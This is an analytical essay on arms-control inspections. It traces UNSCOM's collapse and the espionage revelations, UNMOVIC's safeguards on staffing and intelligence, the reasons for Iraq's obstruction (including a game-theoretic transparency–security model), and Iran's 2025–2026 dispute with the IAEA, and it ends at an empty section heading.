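Vest and Madsen wrote in February 1999 that "what ultimately killed UNSCOM" was the revelation that the US government had manipulated it. The Washington Institute's *Disarming Iraq*, published a few weeks later, attributed UNSCOM's end to the Operation Desert Fox bombing campaign. Both appeared months before the Security Council replaced UNSCOM, and neither gives enough weight to what had happened before the bombing.

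Iraq had already halted both the searches and the monitoring in 1998, and it obstructed the searches again after letting them resume in November. When newspapers first reported on eavesdropping, UNSCOM had done barely four weeks of full inspections in the previous five months.

The Council's support for UNSCOM had started to weaken earlier. *Iraq*, a chronology by the Arms Control Association, an American research group, traces the first signs to July 1992. Iraq had kept inspectors out of its agriculture ministry for three weeks. The United States threatened force to get them in, but the Council did not. The inspectors entered under a deal that excluded American, British and French inspectors. In October 1997 China, France and Russia were among five members that abstained on a resolution demanding access for UNSCOM. Days later Iraq ordered American inspectors out of the country.

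Sanctions were the main cause of the split. Under the 1991 ceasefire terms, the export ban would end once Iraq disarmed. In the spring of 1997 Secretary of State Albright said that the United States opposed lifting sanctions automatically once it did, and implied that they should stay for as long as Saddam Hussein ruled. If that was the policy, Iraq had nothing to gain by cooperating. Other governments wanted to trade with Iraq again or worried about the harm sanctions did to its civilians, while every unfinished UNSCOM file gave Washington a reason to keep them.

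Inspections were already failing before the bombing, and Iraq declared during the strikes that they were over. Early in January it asked the UN to replace British and American staff in its humanitarian programme. The UN's lawyers refused the day before the *Post* and the *Globe* published. France had already given up on UNSCOM. On 20 December, more than two weeks before the disclosures, President Jacques Chirac called for "fresh organization, fresh methods", according to the Arms Control Association.

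Later events are even stronger evidence that the spying was not the main obstacle. In 1999 the rival drafts for a new resolution differed over sanctions, not over how to prevent spying. According to the Arms Control Association, they differed on when to suspend sanctions, how far to lift them, how to restore them, and who would control Iraq's export earnings. Iraq repeated in June that it would not consider inspectors without relief from sanctions first. It then kept UNSCOM's successor out for almost three years, although that body had new staff and strict rules about intelligence.

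The disclosures made it much harder to revive UNSCOM under its own name. Britain, its firmest supporter on the Council after the United States, joined the Netherlands in proposing a "nearly identical successor" with a different name, which suggests that by mid-1999 even UNSCOM's supporters saw the old name as a liability. The disclosures also weakened the American argument that only Iraq stood to gain from replacing the commission. On the day the story broke, a senior American policymaker told Gellman that Washington would have to see whether it could "put together a broader consensus" on who should verify Iraq's compliance. Without the disclosures, the Council would probably still have replaced UNSCOM, but it would have had less reason to change who paid the inspectors and what they could tell governments.

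### The Amorim panel

The Council ordered a review on 30 January 1999 and asked Celso Amorim, Brazil's ambassador to the UN, to lead it. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, eleven of the twenty members of his disarmament panel represented UNSCOM and three came from the IAEA. Charles Duelfer and Nikita Smidovich took part. The panel met for a week in February and another in late March, and Gellman's article on the antennas came out between the sessions.

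*Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the panels established* (Amorim, 1999) reported that "the bulk of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes has been eliminated". UNSCOM had accounted for 817 of Iraq's 819 imported long-range missiles and had supervised or certified the destruction of more than 88,000 chemical munitions and over 600 tonnes of chemical agents. The IAEA saw no sign that Iraq had nuclear weapons or any meaningful amount of material for them. Biological weapons were the weakest area, because UNSCOM had never accepted Iraq's account of its programme as complete, and Iraq could make new agents quickly with simple equipment.

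Members of the two inspecting bodies were partly judging their own work, and some of the chemical accounting relied on Iraqi figures that UNSCOM had not fully verified. The finding is nevertheless well supported, since searchers found no stockpiles after the 2003 invasion.

Although the panel found that most of the weapons were gone, it proposed a system that its report, quoted by Springer, called "if anything, more intrusive than the one so far practiced". UNSCOM had kept its monitoring separate from the search for hidden weapons because it assumed the search would eventually finish. The panel thought the search had perhaps reached a "point of impasse", where further investigating the past produced less and less, and it proposed merging the two. Monitors would assume that Iraq knew how to rebuild its weapons and might have kept some materials. They would inspect military sites regularly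 and investigate the old questions as they went. The fewer questions Iraq answered, the more intrusive the monitoring would have to be.

This allowed Russia and France to say that the open-ended search was over, and the United States to say that inspectors would keep every right they had. Rubin welcomed the report within two days. But the change would also end the distinction between the kind of visit that Iraq seldom minded and the kind that it fought.

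The panel did not discuss whether the spying stories were true, but several of its recommendations would have made such operations harder. It advised the UN to employ inspectors directly wherever possible and to limit its use of "cost-free" experts, who stay on their governments' payrolls. It wanted intelligence to flow one way only, from governments to inspectors. It also asked that monitoring technology be bought independently, that all equipment installed in Iraq, "including power units", have specifications, and that qualified people maintain it. These measures might have exposed the hidden antennas.

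Other advice concerned Butler's conduct. The panel wanted inspectors to keep their public comments factual and leave political judgements to the Council. It also suggested turning the commission into a body that met at least every three months and could consider Iraqi complaints about inspections.

### From Resolution 1284 to UNMOVIC's rules

The Council took another nine months to agree on a resolution. On 17 December 1999 it adopted Resolution 1284 by eleven votes to none, with China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstaining (United Nations, 1999). The resolution created the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), gave it UNSCOM's powers and archives, and offered to suspend sanctions if Iraq met certain conditions. Three of the five permanent members had abstained, so Iraq could still hope that the Council would not enforce the resolution.

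Annan wanted Ekéus to run UNMOVIC. Russia objected that Iraq would not accept him and that his past at UNSCOM made him a poor candidate, the Jamestown Foundation reported. The job went to Hans Blix, the former head of the IAEA, who started on 1 March 2000 and submitted his organisational plan five weeks later. The plan, issued by the United Nations (2000), turned much of the panel's advice into working rules:

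| Subject | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC under Blix's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | Governments lent most of the staff and paid them | UN contracts; experts paid by governments only in special circumstances, with the chairman's express approval |
| Funding | Donations and frozen Iraqi assets, then Iraqi oil money from December 1996 | A small share of Iraqi oil money |
| Training | Teams prepared partly at Gateway, which four governments ran | UNMOVIC's own courses, which outside experts had to complete before joining its roster |
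| Intelligence | Exchanges with several agencies, including debriefings after inspections | One-way, through the chairman and a single office |
| Equipment | Governments supplied much of it and sometimes operated it | UNMOVIC responsible for installing and maintaining it |

The rule on employment changed the most. UNMOVIC's staff became international civil servants under Article 100 of the UN Charter, which forbids them to seek or receive instructions from any government and forbids governments to try to influence them. UNSCOM's inspectors had made a similar promise in their contracts, but many depended on a government for their salary and their next job, whereas UNMOVIC's staff depended on the UN, at least while their contracts lasted. About two-thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had already left. The plan gave the remaining government-paid staff no automatic right to a post, but they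 could compete for one with other applicants.

Governments kept paying UNSCOM's inspectors even when oil money was available. Under UNMOVIC, Blix used the oil money for salaries, and the commission could not have kept the new employment rule without it.

UNMOVIC recruits studied weapons technology, civilian industry, monitoring methods, safety, and "national sensitivities and the proper handling of adversarial situations". The second training course was under way by November 2000, when Blix lectured to the trainees in Paris (Blix, 2000, *The Role of International Monitoring, Inspection and Verification*). Inspections did not begin for another two years. Blix also planned a UN field office in Bahrain, where Gateway had been based.

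The rule on intelligence responded most directly to the scandal. Governments could give intelligence only to Blix or to the head of a new Office for Outside Information. That official judged whether the material was useful and shared it only with people Blix named. The plan stated that the flow "must be one-way only". *Seeking the Truth* (Powell, 2004) records Blix later telling a Berkeley audience that intelligence agencies would give the inspectors tips on where to look, but would "understand that there is no quid pro quo".

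The rule had a gap. Inspectors sometimes needed to ask what a tip meant, so the plan allowed them to talk with the agencies, both to seek clarification and "to indicate what may be of particular interest". If an inspector asked an agency about one building in a military compound, the agency would learn that the inspectors had noticed something there. Still, such questions revealed far less than Washington had received from UNSCOM.

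Blix did not develop some of the panel's suggestions. He gave UNMOVIC an advisory College of Commissioners but did not list Iraqi complaints among its tasks. He made a UN division responsible for installing equipment but still expected governments to help supply it, and the plan described no independent test for hidden parts. The plan also described no procedure for checking whether a recruit had worked for an intelligence service, which UNSCOM had never checked either. Duelfer had told Crossette that he did not care where a country found its experts, since "the Red Cross doesn't have chemical weapons experts". A UN contract made an inspector answerable to Blix, but many people with the right skills had learned them in government service and might expect to return to it.

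The Council approved the plan quickly, but *UN Security Council Approves UNMOVIC Plan* (Matthew Rice, 2000) reports that Lavrov complained it lacked "a significant political component" that would avoid conflict with Iraq. Tariq Aziz said on 17 April that Iraq had no intention of letting inspectors return.

### The inspections of 2002 and 2003

Iraq admitted UNMOVIC only in November 2002, when the United States was threatening to invade. On 8 November the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, which promised inspectors immediate and unrestricted access to every site, including those previously subject to special procedures. The resolution also let inspectors interview Iraqis without officials present and take them abroad for interviews (Silverman 2002, *Former U.N. Weapons Inspectors Describe Iraq's Concealment Tactics*). Blix's teams carried out about 700 inspections at 500 sites before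 the invasion, according to ritimo's *Former Chief UN Weapons Inspector Hans Blix*.

As the inspectors arrived in Baghdad, Blix said he could not rule out that there were spies among them, and that he would order any he found off the team. The Institute for Public Accuracy, which relayed the Reuters report, also quoted Susan Wright, a historian of biological weapons policy, who cited Blix's figure that thirty of the inspectors were American, more than from any other country. Blix was acknowledging the limits of his rules. They prevented inspectors from openly reporting to a government, and removed the paid secondments and official debriefings that had made this routine, but they could not stop anyone from talking in private after going home.

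No scandal like that of 1999 followed UNMOVIC's inspections. This is only weak evidence that they weren't used for intelligence, because they lasted less than four months, and the antennas in UNSCOM's relays had stayed secret for three years.

American officials had a different complaint. An undated US government briefing slide, *Weaknesses of UNMOVIC*, described the new body as "structured to reduce USG [US government] influence". The officials objected that only one American held a top post and that the UN had chosen the chairman and staff with Iraqi "sensitivities" in mind. They expected UNMOVIC to be less effective for the same reason that other countries found it more acceptable. They also warned that a smaller American presence might discourage Washington from sharing some of its most sensitive intelligence.

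The point about expertise was fair, since many experienced inspectors had left with UNSCOM. The warning about intelligence was about a decision that the US government itself would make. Amorim's panel had already noted that governments would share more with an organisation whose security they trusted. UNMOVIC had to earn that trust without the close working ties that had given UNSCOM so much information.

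The complaints became personal as the inspections approached. The Nation's *Blix Not Bombs* reports that Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, had the CIA investigate Blix and reportedly "hit the ceiling" when the agency's findings did not suit him. The British Foreign Office noted "a continued whispering campaign" against Blix in the American press, according to the Iraq Inquiry. British officials wanted demanding inspections too, but thought that pushing UNMOVIC to do too much before it was ready would only cause mistakes. The Iraqis denounced Blix as a spy.

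The tips from intelligence agencies were poor. Before the inspections resumed, Blix said in Arms Control Today's *Anticipating Inspections* that his contacts with the agencies had produced "nothing significant". Once his teams were in Iraq, he said in PBS's *Hans Blix responding to Iraq* that the best thing would be for a government with evidence of hidden weapons to tell the inspectors where they were. One tip did lead to a stash of documents, which fitted the agencies' long-held suspicion that Iraq was hiding papers in private homes and farmhouses. But Blix said in Arms Control Today's *Interview with Hans Blix* that a scientist might have taken work home, and that the inspectors never found another cache.

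Iraq turned out to have no stockpiles, so no agency could have told Blix where to find them, and these thin results need not be due to the one-way rule or American distrust. The inspections of 2002 and 2003 therefore cannot settle whether the rule deprives inspectors of good information. They do suggest that UNMOVIC could judge governments' intelligence more independently than it might have if those governments had also paid its staff. Blix said in a speech published by the Carnegie Endowment (2004) that he had become "increasingly skeptical" of the American and British evidence. Arab News reported that in February 2003 he warned Tony Blair and Condoleezza Rice, then the US national security adviser, that Saddam Hussein might have no weapons of mass destruction.

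The rules on staffing and intelligence in Blix's plan also applied only to UNMOVIC, so they could not have protected Security Council diplomats from eavesdropping. In March 2003 the *Observer*, a British newspaper, published a leaked memo in which an NSA official asked for closer eavesdropping on the delegations of undecided Council members. Katharine Gun, a translator at Britain's signals intelligence agency, admitted leaking it. Governments did not need an inspector's help to find out how the Council would vote on a war.

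The plan could not prevent the war either. The United States and Britain had cited Butler's report as their reason for bombing Iraq in 1998. In 2003 Blix told them that he doubted their evidence, and they invaded anyway. His inspectors left Iraq that March, as Butler's had in December 1998, because an American attack was about to begin.

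## How fear for Saddam Hussein's safety affected Iraq's cooperation

After the 2003 invasion, American forces captured Saddam Hussein's files and tape recordings, and interrogators questioned his ministers in prison. This evidence showed that Iraq had secretly destroyed most of the weapons it was hiding from the UN in 1991. Iraq nevertheless obstructed inspectors for years afterwards. Fear for the president's safety explains much of the obstruction after 1995, especially at the offices and barracks of his guards. It explains less about the earlier years, when Iraq was hiding weapons programmes, or about the decision in 1998 to stop cooperating altogether.

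The fullest account is the 2004 report of the Iraq Survey Group. Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's former deputy chairman, led the group by then, so he was partly investigating a dispute he had been involved in. Many of his witnesses were prisoners with reason to please their captors or to blame Hussein Kamel, who was dead. The tapes of Saddam Hussein's meetings are better evidence of what Iraqi leaders thought at the time, although ministers had to be careful what they said in front of him.

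### What Iraq was hiding

In the spring of 1991 Iraq's weapons scientists advised the government to declare everything. *Cheaters Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2023), an Oxford lecture based on Iraqi and UN papers, describes how Kamel overruled them and decided to declare only what foreigners already knew. The inspectors were much more thorough than he expected. In July Saddam Hussein ordered Kamel to secretly destroy large numbers of undeclared weapons, and Iraq kept too few records to prove later what it had done. Amir al-Saadi, a presidential adviser, told the Survey Group that this decision had hurt Iraq as badly as the invasion of Kuwait.

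Iraq's security services had carried out much of the destruction of the weapons, and the government refused to implicate them in anything it told the UN. So even after the government admitted the destruction, it could not give a convincing account of who had done it and how.

Iraq also kept truckloads of technical documents. When Kamel defected in August 1995, men from the SRG burned them for nearly two days, destroying about a quarter. Then someone thought of blaming Kamel, and the men drove the rest to his chicken farm for UNSCOM to find. Inspectors noticed pebbles in the dust on the boxes, as if someone had thrown dirt over them to make them look long forgotten.

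*Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter on Iraq's disarmament, quotes the CIA's later findings that this clumsy handover was "a genuine attempt to come clean" while saving face, and that major concealment operations ended in 1995. At the time, the inspectors had just learned that Iraq had deceived them for four years and was lying about where the boxes came from, so they had little reason to think the handover was genuine.

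The SSO went on hiding papers, but many had nothing to do with weapons. Two of its senior officers told the Survey Group that Saddam Hussein's son Qusay had ordered that when inspectors came, staff should hide war plans, staff lists, financial records, any orders from the president and anything about his family. Officers took the papers home and brought them back after the inspectors had gone.

### How each inspection made the next one worse

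After the discovery at the farm, UNSCOM was looking for documents more than weapons, and it focused its inspections on offices connected with the most senior government officials. An SSO officer travelled with the inspectors. When he learned where they were going, he sent the site a coded warning by walkie-talkie. The officer in charge there could use any means necessary to keep the team out until his men had cleared the building. Because the SSO also guarded the president, inspectors waiting at the gate could not tell whether its men were removing secrets about weapons or about the president's security.

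They usually assumed the worst, as American intelligence had from the start. In October 1991 the CIA judged that Iraq was defying the UN mainly to preserve its future options, and less because it feared exposing its past. Braut-Hegghammer considers this view sensible for 1991 but found that nobody seriously reconsidered it later.

UNSCOM responded to each refusal by asking to see more sensitive places, including the palaces. According to the CIA's later studies, Iraqi leaders took the investigation of their concealment as proof that the weapons issue was a pretext for overthrowing them. This gave them more reason to refuse, and the next refusal looked to UNSCOM like more evidence of weapons. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) cites research by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz on captured tapes in which Saddam Hussein and his officials discuss whether agreeing to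 the inspectors' latest request would endanger the government's internal security.

Iraq's fear for Saddam Hussein's safety was reasonable, given American eavesdropping, support for plots against him and, later, the bombing of his guards' buildings. Iraq also risked little by delaying the inspectors. According to an article in The Foreign Service Journal (2010), the worst it could expect for holding up a team for an hour or two was continued sanctions and very limited air strikes.

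Some outsiders partly understood this at the time. A Washington Institute analysis of the crisis listed several probable reasons for Iraq's behavior, including UNSCOM's push to uncover the concealment mechanism and Iraq's wish to keep whatever weapons it could. Some American intelligence analysts also suggested that Iraq was worried about the regime's security. But senior American officials generally assumed that when Iraq refused access to a site, it was hiding weapons there.

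### The air force document

On 18 July 1998 an UNSCOM team searching the operations room of Iraq's air force headquarters found a document on the chemical munitions used in the war with Iran. UNSCOM wanted the document to help check whether the number of chemical bombs Iraq had made matched the total used, destroyed and left over. If the air force had dropped fewer bombs than Iraq claimed, some might still exist.

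The chief inspector asked for a copy of the document and left the original where it was. Iraqi officials agreed, then changed their minds and offered only a censored copy or the chance to take notes. When the chief inspector objected, they took the document out of the inspector's hands. UNSCOM never got it back and saw the incident as confirmation that Iraq was still concealing weapons.

Hussam Amin, who ran the Iraqi directorate that dealt with inspectors, gave the Survey Group a different explanation. He said Iraq would not hand over anything that described its use of chemical weapons, because Iran might use it to sue for compensation. Tariq Aziz said a senior committee had also considered the delivery times and methods in the document sensitive. Amin blamed the discovery on a brigadier's laziness, since the brigadier had more than an hour to hide the document while the inspectors waited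 at the entrance. A court sent the brigadier to prison.

Amin's complaint that the brigadier should have used the delay to hide evidence confirms that UNSCOM was right that Iraq had something to hide. But he and Aziz both said the secret concerned what Iraq had done in the 1980s. They were speaking as prisoners after the war, but the absence of stockpiles in 2003 supports their account. Neither man's explanation involved Saddam's safety, and the document came from the air force, not from Saddam's guards.

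The dispute also led Saddam Hussein to set up a committee to purge the military industries of records of past programmes, so that inspectors could not make another such discovery. Some of those records might have helped Iraq prove that the weapons were gone. The Survey Group concluded that the breakdowns of that summer "probably would have occurred whether or not Iraq retained WMD".

### Other reasons for obstruction

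Iraqi officials were afraid of confessing to old lies. Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, argues that both new admissions and continued denial made the Security Council less likely to lift sanctions. In 1995 Aziz wanted to admit to the biological weapons programme. Kamel objected that Iraq had hidden parts of it in its chemical declarations, so an admission would reopen every file. In July the government compromised by admitting that it had made biological agents in bulk but denying that it had ever put them into weapons, a denial that hardly anyone could believe.

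*Harrer on Iraqi WMD* (2020) quotes Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading scientist in the nuclear programme: "One cover-up led to another, and another". Officials also feared prosecution. Iraq had tested biological weapons on political prisoners, and Braut-Hegghammer found that senior officials had discussed the Nuremberg trials as something to avoid.

Even when the leaders wanted to cooperate, their staff did not always obey. In early 2003 Amin spent hours pleading with his subordinates to give the inspectors what they wanted. Some people hid valuable designs in their gardens, hoping to sell them or waiting for the government to fall. Iraq also ordered its personnel not to mention nerve gas in any communication, fearing that eavesdroppers would think it still had some, but outsiders took such precautions as attempts to hide evidence.

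This account explains Iraq's evasive declarations better than fear for Saddam Hussein's safety does. However, it does not explain why Iraq repeatedly let inspectors into factories but stopped them at guard compounds.

*Sanctions with Inspectors* puts more weight on American policy, arguing that Iraq stopped making concessions because it doubted that any amount of disarmament would end the sanctions. Saddam Hussein told his advisers more than once that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. In a recording from August 1991, he complains that he has given up all his weapons and received "not even a piece of bread" in exchange. He was exaggerating, since his government was still hiding a great deal, but Albright's 1997 statement that disarmament alone would not end sanctions confirmed his doubts about the Americans. Ekéus later acknowledged that lifting sanctions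 had been "politically untenable for the American leadership".

Doubts about sanctions relief best explain why Iraq gave up on inspections and, in October 1998, ended even the routine monitoring of its factories. The monitors posed little threat to Saddam, but he saw nothing to gain by keeping them. The chapter gives weight to fears for the regime mainly after 1998, which is probably too late, because Special Republican Guard and Special Security Organization guards had been blocking inspectors since 1996, while Iraq was still accepting routine visits. Fear for Saddam's safety helps explain which sites Iraq closed to inspectors first.

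A popular theory after the war was that Iraq had been bluffing to deter Iran. *Beware of Dog* calls this feasible, drawing on Saddam Hussein's interviews with the FBI after his capture. UN inspectors had suggested as early as 1992 that Iraq did not want its neighbours to see it disarmed. But *Sanctions with Inspectors* reports no new evidence for the theory, and Coe and Vaynman, citing Koblentz, say that the evidence contradicts it. Iraq's behaviour is also hard to reconcile with a bluff. It publicly denied having weapons, made scientists sign promises to surrender their documents on pain of death, and told its guards not to talk about nerve gas. Saddam Hussein could have hidden a bluff from his ministers, so the lack of evidence does not quite rule it out. Iran did influence the dispute over the air force document, but because it might take legal action.

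Coe and Vaynman report that nearly all the blocked inspections involved palaces or security organisations. Iraq would also have blocked these inspections if it had been hiding weapons with Saddam's guards, so their location does not clearly show that it feared for his safety. Qusay's orders to hide a list of bodyguards are stronger evidence, because hiding the list would not protect a weapons programme but would make sense if the government feared an assassination or a coup.

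### The trade-off between transparency and security

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman treat Iraq as an example of a general problem they call the transparency–security trade-off. An arms control agreement has to reveal enough to make cheating too risky, but not so much that the other side would rather use the information to attack.

In the model, one state might secretly arm and another wants to prevent it. In each round, the two divide something worth 1 unit. The first state can let inspectors in, which raises the probability τ (tau) that the other will detect an attempt to arm. But the inspectors may also learn things that would help the other state in a conflict, which here includes air strikes, invasion, sanctions, an arms race or support for a coup.

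The table applies the model to the United States and Iraq, using simplified notation. The values are invented to show the arithmetic, and g is the advantage the United States gains from what inspectors reveal.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | How much a payoff in the next round counts compared with one now | 0.9 |
| λ | Chance that one round of secret work produces the weapon | 0.2 |
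| k | Cost of that work to Iraq | 0.09 |
| N | Value of a conflict to Iraq once it has the weapon | 7 |
| C | What Iraq can expect without the weapon if it shuts inspectors out and there is no deal | 3 |
| A | Value of a conflict to the United States while inspectors are in Iraq | 6 + g |
| B | Value of the same conflict to Iraq | 3 − g |
| S | What both sides together save by avoiding conflict: 1/(1 − δ) − A − B | 1 |

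With δ at 0.9, lasting peace is worth 1/(1 − δ), or 10 units, to the two sides together. When inspections would help the United States in a conflict, a deal has to meet two conditions:

**Transparency:** δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(N − B) − k

**Security:** 1 + δA − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)C] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

The left side of the first condition is the most Iraq can expect to lose by cheating. It equals the reward for honesty, which is at most S, multiplied by the chance that Iraq's work comes to light, either because it succeeds or because inspectors detect it. The right side is what Iraq can expect to gain by cheating, minus the cost.

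The second condition concerns what each side could gain by abandoning the deal. The United States could attack using what it had learned, and Iraq could expel the inspectors and rush to arm. If these two options combined are worth more than peace, no division of the benefits will satisfy both sides.

With the numbers in the table, the first condition becomes τ ≥ 0.625 + 0.25g, and the second becomes g ≤ 0.3. Suppose that satellites and spies alone would detect cheating 20 per cent of the time. That is well below the 62.5 per cent minimum, so a deal needs inspectors. If every extra ten percentage points of detection gives the United States an advantage of 0.04 units, inspections must raise the detection rate to at least 67 per cent, and they remain safe for Iraq up to 95 per cent, which leaves plenty of room for a deal.

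If the same inspectors have to search the offices of the president's bodyguards, and every ten points gives the United States 0.1 units, inspections must detect at least 77 per cent of cheating but become unsafe for Iraq above 50 per cent. No level of inspection satisfies both sides, even though a conflict would leave them worse off overall.

Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq was in this second position. It had strong reasons to cheat, because it knew how to make the weapons and they would have greatly increased its power. Former officials told the Survey Group that Saddam Hussein wanted to keep his scientists together, and several believed that he would restart the programmes once sanctions ended. American intelligence had missed much of Iraq's earlier work, so the United States could not rely on satellites and spies. Inspectors could not rule out hidden weapons without searching the palaces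 and the SSO, where they would also learn how to reach Saddam.

In principle, an independent inspectorate can protect the inspected state's secrets by telling the other side only whether that state has complied. Coe and Vaynman note that this works only if both sides trust the inspectorate, and that the United States reportedly penetrated UNSCOM.

The model fits the disputes over guard compounds well, but Coe and Vaynman also claim that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted even the most intrusive inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. This assumes that the United States would have settled for a disarmed Iraq under Saddam Hussein. Albright's statement suggests otherwise, and in October 1998 Congress passed the Iraq Liberation Act, which made his removal official American policy. Coe and Vaynman also cite the Survey Group's search as proof that sufficiently thorough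 inspections were possible at modest cost, but it took place after the United States had occupied Iraq and overthrown the government that such inspections might have endangered.

Iraq relaxed its limits on inspections in 2002 and 2003, when it faced an invasion, and opened even presidential sites to UNMOVIC. In the model's terms, C had fallen because shutting inspectors out had become much more dangerous, and a lower C makes the security condition easier to meet. UNMOVIC's stricter rules on intelligence may also have helped, but Iraqi officials still feared espionage. SSO men accompanied inspection teams to warn the president's guards of their approach, and Iraq's intelligence service assigned as many as five minders to each inspector.

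## Iran's accusations against the International Atomic Energy Agency, 2025–2026

Iraq spent years accusing UNSCOM's inspectors of spying before American officials confirmed part of the accusation. Iran now makes similar accusations against the IAEA, whose inspectors it has kept out of its bombed nuclear sites since June 2025. Iran has good evidence that the agency's confidential reports leak, but the only support for its much graver charge, that the agency passes secrets to Iran's enemies, is statements by Iranian officials.

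### What the IAEA may inspect and who reads the results

The IAEA works in Iran under a 1974 safeguards agreement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires every member without nuclear weapons to have such an agreement, so that inspectors can check that it is not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (4 June 2026) lists 22 nuclear facilities that Iran has declared and one smaller location in Tehran. Iran must describe the design of each facility, keep accounts of its nuclear material and let inspectors verify both.

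Unlike UNSCOM's inspectors in Iraq, the agency's inspectors have no general right to enter any building they choose. A supplementary agreement, the Additional Protocol, would let them visit more places, but Iran stopped applying it in February 2021. That month Iran also stopped following a rule that requires it to tell the agency about a new facility as soon as it decides to build one.

The safeguards agreement limits what the agency may do with the information. The IAEA's *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021) contains a letter to Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, in which Iran quoted the main rules. The agency may ask only for the minimum it needs. If Iran considers a design especially sensitive, inspectors have to study it on Iranian premises. The agency may not pass on anything it learns to any state, organisation or person. The exception is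 that it may give specific information to its own staff and its Board of Governors, "only to the extent necessary".

That exception matters because the Board consists of 35 governments, including the United States. Grossi reports to it every quarter. His reports go to the agency's member states marked "for official use only", and the Board usually releases them after it meets. The report of 4 June 2026 became public on 10 June. Israel is also a member state, so the two countries that bombed Iran both receive the agency's reports on it lawfully.

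### How the inspectors lost access

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in "non-compliance" with its safeguards agreement. The finding was mostly about past activity. Iran had failed to explain uranium traces that inspectors had detected at undeclared sites. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Western officials suspect the traces could be evidence of a secret weapons programme that lasted until 2003. Iran says its nuclear programme has always been peaceful.

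On the same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The agency planned to inspect it on the 13th, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that day. The attacks continued until 24 June, and the United States struck three facilities on the 22nd. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the bombing began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety.

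Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a law on 2 July suspending cooperation with the agency. Grossi replied that Iran could not suspend the safeguards agreement under any circumstances. In September he and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. Grossi told the Board that by November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities but not to the bombed ones (IAEA, 2025). On 20 November the Board passed a resolution demanding information on Iran's uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement over.

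Iran and the agency were still exchanging letters when the next war began. On 2 February 2026 Iran wrote that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". On 18 February the agency offered to examine the Isfahan plant's design in Tehran if Iran did not yet want inspectors at the site. Grossi advised on verification at indirect talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva on 17 and 26 February. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, and the agency stopped its inspections a second time.

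Since then inspectors have visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, in June and September 2026. On 9 September the Board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council, with Russia, China and Niger against. According to a statement published by the UK government (2026), the Board was legally obliged to report Iran once it had found non-compliance, and had repeatedly delayed doing so since June 2025 to give Iran time to cooperate. The Security Council is unlikely to act because Russia and China have vetoes.

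Grossi told the Security Council in October that granting access was "Iran's legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Iranian officials have given several different conditions for it:

- In August, Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, wanted an approved protocol for inspecting nuclear sites in wartime, as reported in Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026).
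- In September, Pezeshkian said that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).
- In November, Iran told the agency that talks on inspections could not proceed while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear sites.
- On 29 November, Eslami said there would be no inspections until the IAEA condemned the attacks, according to Sputnik's *Iran Refuses IAEA Inspections Until Attacks on Nuclear Facilities Are Condemned* (2026).

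### The charge that the agency passes on secrets

Eslami made his most serious accusation in early November 2026, in an interview with the Russian broadcaster RT. *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026), from the Cuban news agency Prensa Latina, quotes him as saying that Grossi "has, in effect, become one of our enemies and one of their followers", and was relaying information to them. The IAEA did not immediately respond, according to the article. Neither it nor Anadolu Agency's Turkish article *İran* mentions any evidence or specifies what Grossi allegedly passed on, when, or to whom.

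Iranian officials have made similar accusations before. In January 2012, after a nuclear scientist was assassinated, a foreign ministry spokesman claimed that inspectors had leaked confidential information about Iran's nuclear experts to the killers. The American blog emptywheel reproduced this claim from Press TV, an Iranian state broadcaster. *Iran warns IAEA confidentiality breaches enabled nuclear sabotage* (2026), published by Iran's state news agency, IRNA, carries a claim that breaches at the IAEA had exposed information that saboteurs later used. Both claims remain allegations by one party to the dispute, published by its own media.

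Iran's accusations could still be true. Inspectors meet Iranian scientists and walk through their plants, and no agency can be certain that none of its staff passes on information. The IAEA's staff rules forbid employees to give confidential information to any government, even after they leave, but UNSCOM's inspectors had signed a similar promise. Specific evidence exposed the spying in Iraq, including classified documents and admissions by American officials. Iran has had plenty of opportunity to offer comparable evidence. Its 2021 letter to Grossi discussed confidentiality at length, but the first concern it listed was the amount of detail in the director general's own reports and briefings.

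Eslami may have been thinking of those reports, in which case he was describing the agency's ordinary work as espionage. Grossi does give the United States information on Iran, because it is a member of the Board he reports to.

Iran has a more concrete reason to worry about individual inspectors. In the autumn of 2026 the United States offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme. Iran complained about the offer in a letter to the IAEA and asked it to ensure that nobody "disclosed, misused or exploited" what the agency knew, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). The reward would be an obvious temptation for an inspector who remembered the inside of an enrichment plant. But the offer also suggests that Washington wants information it is not getting from the agency.

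### Leaked reports and detailed ones

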